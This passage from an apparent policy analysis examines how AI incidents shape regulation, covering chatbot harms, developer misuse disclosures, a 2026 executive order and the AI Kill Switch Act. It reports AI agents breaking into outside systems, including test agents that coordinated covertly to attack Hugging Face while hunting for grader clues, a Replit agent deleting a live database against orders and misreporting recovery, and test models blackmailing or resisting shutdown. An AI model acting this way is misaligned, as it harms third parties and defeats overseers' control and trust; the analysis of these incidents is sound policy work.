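Canada is taking the same approach. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) describes Bill C-34, a digital safety bill that the government introduced before the *Mother Jones* reports appeared. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis procedures for self-harm and violence. It had not passed by late September. Prime Minister Mark Carney said his government had been studying the subject independently of Sharma's request, which suggests that the shooting made the bill more urgent but did not change the kind of regulation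 it proposed.

But some complaints concern the model itself. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) covers the case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after mixing drugs and alcohol. His parents say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use, but began to do so after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024. They accuse the company of skipping safety tests to keep up with Google. If they are right, the failure happened before release and affected every user of the model, so a rule on pre-release testing would address it more directly than a reminder to take a break.

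Rules for a product can also fail to cover the same AI in a different setting. Ofcom could investigate Grok's images on X, but not those made in the standalone Grok app, because of gaps in British law on chatbots. The company restricted the app anyway after talks with the regulator, but another company might have refused.

### Exceptions

The EU's ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material comes closest to a rule on models. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The Grok scandal led the European Parliament and member states to add it to a bill already in progress, and to intervene "at the level of AI models themselves" (Caroli, *What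 the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, 2026). The bill's main purpose was to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

The details of the ban show that Caroli's phrase is a little too strong. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider may not market a system whose purpose is to make such images, or a general-purpose system if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards don't reliably prevent them. Adequate safeguards could include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A developer of a large image model will therefore have to change how it trains the model, which an ordinary application rule would not require. But the duty concerns one kind of content and applies equally to a tiny app, so it would not make anyone test whether a model can attack a power grid.

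California has a second partial exception, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 and which Nelson's parents cite in their suit. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to developers whatever their product, so it could matter after a large disaster as well as a single death. But it only removes a defence, so plaintiffs must still prove their case, and it does not require developers to test anything.

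The mass shooting that Daniel Didech cited in support of Illinois's SB 315 helped pass a frontier-model rule, although neither the bill's audits nor its incident reports would have alerted the police to a violent user. Didech could use the shooting this way because he already had a frontier bill to pass, whereas Carney's government had a digital safety bill.

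## Developers' own reports of misuse and dangerous capabilities

Families, regulators and journalists exposed most of the harms from chatbots and robotaxis. Sometimes, though, a developer itself reports that it has caught someone misusing its model, or that it found in testing that a new model is dangerous. These reports are an unusual trigger for regulation. Attribution is quick because the developer has the logs and has announced that its own AI was involved, but the developer also chooses which facts to publish and is the first to say what lawmakers should learn from them.

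### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic code-named the attackers GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them.

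Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack. The company called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention, but it admitted that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The announcement first claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error had made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was. Outsiders could doubt such a figure, but they couldn't check it without the logs.

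Many security experts doubted Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and that others suspected marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a similar mix of alarm and scepticism about how autonomous the operation was. Both sides may be right, because Claude could have done most of the work while people made the most important decisions, such as picking the targets and approving each break-in. Critics could therefore question how independently Claude had acted without denying that the hackers had used it.

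### What politicians took from it

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, warned on social media that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became "a national priority tomorrow", according to Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who was reportedly about to leave Meta, replied publicly by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

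The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was friendlier. On 26 November its Republican chairman and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to testify. Their letter commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, CyberScoop reported. They relied heavily on the company for their facts, as 11 of the letter's 12 footnotes appear to cite Anthropic's report and the other cites newspaper coverage. The chairmen also accepted Anthropic's view of its conduct, writing that the case showed what hackers could achieve "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". They cited no outside investigator for either claim about Anthropic's conduct.

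A week later Senators Hassan and Ernst, a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. They asked whether he knew of similar attacks and how Congress could help him counter them.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to the hearing on 17 December. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), he asked for government testing of models for national security capabilities, faster sharing of information about threats, and better tools for people who defend computer systems. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked Anthropic for its report.

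The Democrats Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner used the attack to criticise President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The hackers had used an American model, so a ban on chip sales would not have stopped them. Michael Coates, a security investor who also testified, gave a better reason to connect the attack to chip sales. He argued that American companies can put safeguards on their own models but lose that control if China can train equally capable ones.

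Magaziner also asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham replied that the hackers had worked hard to hide what they were doing. When Magaziner asked whether the country needed baseline standards for commercial AI products, a Google vice-president described a security framework the company had published. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, doubted that Congress could regulate AI at all, saying, "It is too fast."

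Anthropic's disclosure led to no federal rule on developers. According to Axios, Ogles suggested after the hearing that his subcommittee could form a working group. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, but the legislature had passed it before the disclosure. Trump had meanwhile signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome.

Carro and Lagnado's bank story left open how people would judge a careful developer after a criminal ordered a hack. Anthropic appeared to have been careful, and most of the politicians at the hearing blamed China and treated Anthropic as a helpful witness. That is some evidence that a developer with good safeguards can avoid blame for a foreign state's attack, although the politicians had heard about the safeguards mainly from Anthropic. The remedies they discussed also followed from blaming China, since chip controls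 and shared warnings are directed at an enemy and would not change the developer's duties.

### The regulatory-capture objection

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he argues that Anthropic scares the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, removing competition from start-ups and open-source models.

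Anthropic does have something to gain, since a report that its model can do the work of a team of hackers advertises the model, and a rich firm can absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than a poor one. LeCun's complaint is strongest for open-weight models. Anthropic stopped the hackers by watching their activity and closing their accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't see who is running it. A law requiring every developer to monitor its users would in effect forbid open release.

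The objection is weaker against the frontier rules that American states have passed. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with high revenue, which include Anthropic but not most of the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect. The government testing that Graham requested in December could burden small developers if it covered them, but he presented it as a way to find national security risks, which arise mostly in the most capable models.

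A self-interested motive also doesn't make a warning false. Johnson & Johnson wanted the 1982 packaging rule so it could sell Tylenol nationwide again, and the new seals still helped buyers notice tampering. Critics who think Anthropic exaggerates would learn more if independent experts could examine its logs. To guarantee that access, lawmakers would have to require developers to provide it, and the same critics tend to oppose such requirements.

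### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic was warning about what attackers could do with such a model, rather than reporting an attack.

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives cited the announcement in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They treated a dangerous model mainly as a problem for the people who maintain software, and feared that AI would find software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. They asked him to bring government and industry together to handle the many discoveries, to consider federal help with repairs, and to expand controlled access to such models for trusted defenders.

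The White House considered something closer to a frontier rule. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate between officials worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and others who did not want to slow the industry. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive.

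He signed a revised version on 2 June, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has two main parts that concern developers:

- Federal agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
- They must also design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

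The draft that Trump abandoned had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues' *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

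The order is not a frontier rule, because developers can decline to take part. But it gives federal agencies a reason to acquire the tests and staff that a binding rule would need, and Congress could later make the tests compulsory. Industry seems to have noticed this. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for technology companies. He said the order otherwise seemed much like earlier drafts, including parts that companies had complained about, and that the government would still set the standard for which models were covered.

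Mythos Preview probably helped bring about the order, but other models and earlier arguments contributed too. Cooper and colleagues write that the order followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit vulnerabilities on a large scale, which fits the Mythos announcement but doesn't single it out. The order's content also fits, since its benchmark covers cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, and its provision for trusted partners resembles the way Anthropic had released the model. The disclosure seems to have affected what officials tested for and when they acted, but their fear of losing ground to other countries had more effect on how strict the order was.

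Despite the voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls that same month that suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August five Democratic senators criticised this approach as ad hoc. Sen. Warner's office (2026) complained that basic questions about how officials were carrying out the June order remained open. The senators warned, according to CyberScoop, that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if the standards behind them are opaque or unpredictable. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that by September the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for a copy of a federal framework, apparently the one the order had called for.

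### Whether disclosure weakens or strengthens the case for rules

There is some evidence that self-disclosure earns trust and so makes rules seem unnecessary. The House committee thanked Anthropic, and its members spent little time on the company's own delay. But the politicians who most wanted regulation, such as Murphy, took the company's account seriously, while Sacks and LeCun, who opposed the rules they thought it wanted, distrusted it. If trust in the developer weakened the case for rules, we would expect the opposite. Disclosure also didn't protect Anthropic from government action. Around the time of the Mythos announcement, the company was in court over a Defense Department decision to treat it as a supply-chain risk, according to IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. The June export controls followed two months later.

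Trust also seems to depend on who caused the harm. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and members of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote to the company about its possible negligence. They objected that it had not released the logs, and they called for hearings and federal guardrails. Eight months earlier, the House committee had praised the company for reporting what Chinese hackers had done.

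The competing claim is that developers' reports supply the evidence for rules. The House committee filled its letter with facts from Anthropic, and witnesses cited them at its hearing. Members of Congress used the Mythos announcement as an example in their own letter. Graham's first request, for government testing of models, reappeared in June as an invitation to developers. But such evidence is easier to use for remedies the developer supports. When a company describes a clever attacker, it gives lawmakers a reason to help it catch attackers. To justify a penalty for weak safeguards, lawmakers would need to know how weak the safeguards were, and that information stays in the company's records.

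Relying on voluntary reports also gives developers a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic faced accusations of marketing and questions from Congress after it published its findings, and a developer that found the same campaign and said nothing would have avoided both. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the espionage campaign, because the law's list of critical safety incidents is narrow. A duty to report serious misuse, and to keep the logs for an independent examiner, would reduce the advantage of staying quiet and give people who distrust Anthropic a way to check its claims.

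Disclosures may also have less effect when they are repeated. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing reports that covered dozens of code-named groups at once, which gave lawmakers no single event to respond to. Warnings from company insiders still got attention that month. When an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. But the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed Washington, so it is hard to tell how much reaction the warning would have drawn by itself.

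## Agents that break into outside systems or defy their developers

Hackers directed the espionage that Anthropic reported in 2025, but in the incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organisations' systems without anyone intending it. Unauthorised acts by agents are therefore the only candidate trigger that has already happened. Nobody disputes that AI was a cause, because the developers have confirmed that their models did it. It is less clear how much people blamed the developers, and whether an agent that disobeys its developer without harming anyone causes the same alarm.

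### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it has broken into a program. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. For the test, it switched off safeguards used in its commercial products so that it could measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with the safeguards on. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

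OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) explains that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agents were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks discussed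 on the message board were among those 198.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts data for many AI tests, mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so these agents could have submitted theirs and passed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had instead said the models went to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions.

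Some agents wrote that the attack was probably out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but argued that it still served the goal. Another paused for the same reason, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. One agent refused to take part, according to a passage quoted by a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the investigators' work on the forum LessWrong.

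The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords for internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and used four accounts belonging to other people on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that its users rely on. Nobody was hurt, and the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and reported the attack to law enforcement.

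Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own research network. A day later they found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

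OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents doing something similar in ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response.

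The outside investigation could not settle whether OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI chose the dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, and those dates excluded the warnings in May. It also kept the right to remove non-public information from their report, and its response to the incident was out of scope. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

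The LessWrong commenter wanted an investigator with the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and thought the law should require one if companies would not agree. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave. Such investigations would make it easier to judge the developer, because they would cover decisions people made before the incident.

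### Why OpenAI took the blame alone

OpenAI trained the models, designed the testing environment, switched off the safeguards and ran the computers the agents worked on. No customer had bought the agents and no criminal had tricked them, so almost no one but OpenAI could be blamed. Fortune (2026) also expected that any liability would probably fall on the company that made the agents. YouGov's poll, which treated the developer and the deployer as one company, fits this case better than any other.

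Experts disagreed about how to describe the agents, but neither view did much to help OpenAI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that talk of a rogue AI deflected some criticism from the company, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University replied, in effect, that the real danger was the agents' independence, because they had chosen their target and planned the attack without human direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports both views. Cools's view implies that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly, and Shea-Blymyer's that it built something it could not control. OpenAI has accepted some of each criticism. CyberScoop reported that the company had concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment, meaning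 the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, as of security.

Under either explanation, the remedy is a rule for frontier developers. Lawmakers can require stronger containment during testing if they blame security, or checks on a model's behavior before developers let it run for days if they blame alignment. Unlike in the hospital case, they could not regulate a deployer instead, because the model was not yet on the market.

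Outsiders mostly blamed OpenAI, although other parties had some part in the events. The agents used previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software and in Hugging Face's own systems, but neither company could have known that hundreds of agents were about to attack, and few people wanted to blame the victim. OpenAI's on-call staff were better candidates for Elish's moral crumple zone, because they had advised that the June test could continue. OpenAI's report mentions that advice and that leaders had not understood the importance of the message board, but it does not name anyone.

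OpenAI took nearly all the blame, but people may not have been very angry. Its victim, Hugging Face, was forgiving. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its help in July, and a Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Delangue later asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* stressed that neither request was a lawsuit. A hospital or a water company might have been much less patient, particularly if somebody had been hurt.

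### When a contractor ran the test

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In every case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm it had contracted to set up the tests, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Meta, Google and OpenAI later confirmed similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

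| Case | Who ran the test | What the agents reached | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Production servers, private code and data | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Three organisations | Anthropic, which accepted responsibility for the fixes |
| Google, May 2026 | Irregular | Three companies | Google, after a newspaper reported it |
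| Meta, disclosed August 2026 | Irregular | An outside organisation | Meta, which pointed to Irregular |
| OpenAI's separate case, disclosed by August 2026 | Irregular | A website with the same name as the fictional target | OpenAI, which pointed to Irregular |
| UK AI Security Institute, disclosed August 2026 | The institute | A real software project and its developers | The institute reported it |

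Anthropic's three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that its systems were real, and obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database. Mythos 5 realised early on that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. It published the package, and 15 outside systems ran it. Only the third, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realised that it had broken into a real company. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

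Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Other developers emphasized the contractor's role more. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular replied that its incidents did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack.

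Google disclosed its case last, although Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* had already noted that Google was on Irregular's customer list, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it did not need to announce them because Gemini had stopped before doing further damage and the safety checks had worked. The companies Gemini entered may disagree that the checks worked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified the authorities.

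A developer that uses a contractor can share the blame with it, as it could with a careless bank or software firm after an ordinary deployment. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed the Google case to human error, which could mean Irregular's, Google's or both. But using a contractor has not protected the developers very well. Most people have never heard of Irregular, and the headlines named Gemini and Claude. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about possible negligence in the tests it had reported.

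The British case leaves open who is responsible when a model does harm during a government test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 access to the internet for an evaluation. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the model created fake online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. Because the institute set the test conditions, a minister who wanted to blame Anthropic would first have to explain what the institute had allowed. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply when The Record asked whether any victims were considering legal action or whether police had contacted the companies.

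### When a customer runs the agent

Blame is easier to divide when the agent works for a customer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted his live database after he had repeatedly told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

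Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically so that an agent could not repeat the mistake. This reasonable remedy required nothing of the developer of the agent's underlying model. Replit relied heavily on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic barely came up in the public debate. Some programmers blamed Lemkin for letting an experimental tool work on a database he needed.

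Almost any rule that Lemkin's case suggested would have applied to companies that sell agents or to the businesses that use them. A legislator could have required backups, or a person's approval before an agent deletes anything. A rule for frontier models would have made sense only if the model tended to ignore instructions in any product it ran in. Showing that would have required comparing it with other models in the same product.

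A later case suggests the same division. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a report that a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 caused an outage of an online portal and fabricated records of the recovery. The entry names developers of agent systems and developers of language models as separate groups connected with the incident, and lists website operators among those harmed. If the portal had belonged to Google, no other party would have been involved.

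Agents run by customers will probably cause far more accidents than agents in developers' own tests, because there are more of them. If so, the typical agent accident will resemble Replit's, and lawmakers may decide that agents are a matter for software vendors and their customers. Incidents during a developer's own testing are rarer but more likely to lead to rules for frontier models. Lawmakers would have found the July break-in harder to interpret if customers' agents had already deleted a hundred databases that month.

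### Defiance that harms nobody outside

Some alarming AI behaviour causes no damage to outsiders. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself by its internal name, Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It told Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Within days of Roose's conversation, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Most people treated this as a problem with a Microsoft product, although OpenAI had trained the underlying model. The chatbot could not have carried out its threats, since it could only write.

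In a 2025 laboratory test, Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The same year, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction.

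Sceptics reply that such tests are contrived. Anthropic deliberately wrote its scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and it reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The model's written reasoning gives the sceptics some support, because in some runs the model wrote that it was probably in a test. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in under 7 percent of those runs, compared with 55 percent of runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real. This suggests that models may behave better when they suspect a test. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming models with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used few controls and readily saw human motives in animals.

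The 2026 incidents weaken this objection without removing it. Nobody designed ExploitGym to tempt agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the agents that called the attack unauthorised were not responding to a scripted story about an affair. But OpenAI had told its models to break into software, trained one to keep trying and given some of them impossible tasks, and Anthropic had told its models that nothing they could reach was real. A sceptic can still argue that these systems were told to hack and hacked the wrong target. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they sought power or freedom. That distinction made little difference to Carro and Lagnado's volunteers, so the public may care about it less than specialists do.

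A day before it admitted the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By itself, this would have been the clearest example yet of a model getting out of its developer's control without doing serious harm. But it became a detail in the coverage of the larger incident, so its separate effect on opinion can't be measured.

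Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The release had been planned for October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI delayed a product that it could have sold, which undermines the claim that only campaigners take such tests seriously. But the decision does not show how dangerous the model was, because OpenAI had spent the summer apologising for its agents and also had a strong commercial reason to avoid another incident.

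### Who is moved by tests alone

Specialists respond most strongly to such evidence. One of the three Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI used the same phrase about its own incident. Both were responding to an actual break-in, but they were most struck by how the agents had cooperated, which a politician focused on the number of victims might not notice.

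California's lawmakers also knew about the test findings, and the sceptics' reply to them, when they wrote SB 53. The law counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception significantly increases the risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The Anthropic blackmail experiment would therefore not be reportable in California. It is debatable whether the July break-in would be, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability and was not designed to make models deceive anyone.

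Elected politicians have mostly used the findings as illustrations. At a House hearing in June 2025, members discussed the blackmail result with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that counted an AI system subverting attempts to shut it down as a loss of control. The bill did not become law. The blackmail result is easy to repeat because it has a villain, a victim and a secret, but easy to dismiss because the executive being blackmailed was fictional.

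The break-ins had real victims and more effect, at least on the industry. Hindustan Times reported that by September they had helped prompt Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. President Trump rejected limits on AI, saying he was more worried about losing America's lead over China. Most people in Engagious' sessions had not noticed even the Hugging Face attack. A test result has to overcome the same lack of attention with less evidence, because no outside victim can come forward and the developer often holds the only records.

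For that reason, defiance in a test will probably lead to a frontier rule only if it follows a real incident or a bill is already in progress. Suppose a developer finds that its model hides mistakes from the staff who supervise it and, unlike OpenAI, releases it anyway. If the model later helps to cause a disaster, the test result becomes evidence that the company knew about the problem, as Boeing knew about the software that brought down two airliners. Without a disaster, outsiders may never learn about the result. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a newspaper report.

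## What lawmakers did after the 2026 agent break-ins

By early December 2026, nearly five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, Congress had passed no binding rule on frontier developers. The break-in should have been a strong trigger for regulation. It had actually happened, OpenAI had admitted that its models did it, few people blamed anyone else, and members of Congress already had draft bills on frontier models. The summer's incidents drew attention to those bills and led to a few new ones, but the main proposals were still in committee at the end of November.

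### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the government's use of export law in June to shut off two Anthropic models.

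The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) had written it before they knew about the break-in. The copy on Lieu's website has a printing date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible.

The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply only to a company that operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write rules requiring such companies to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely.

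A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

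If the department decided that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Violations of the act would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

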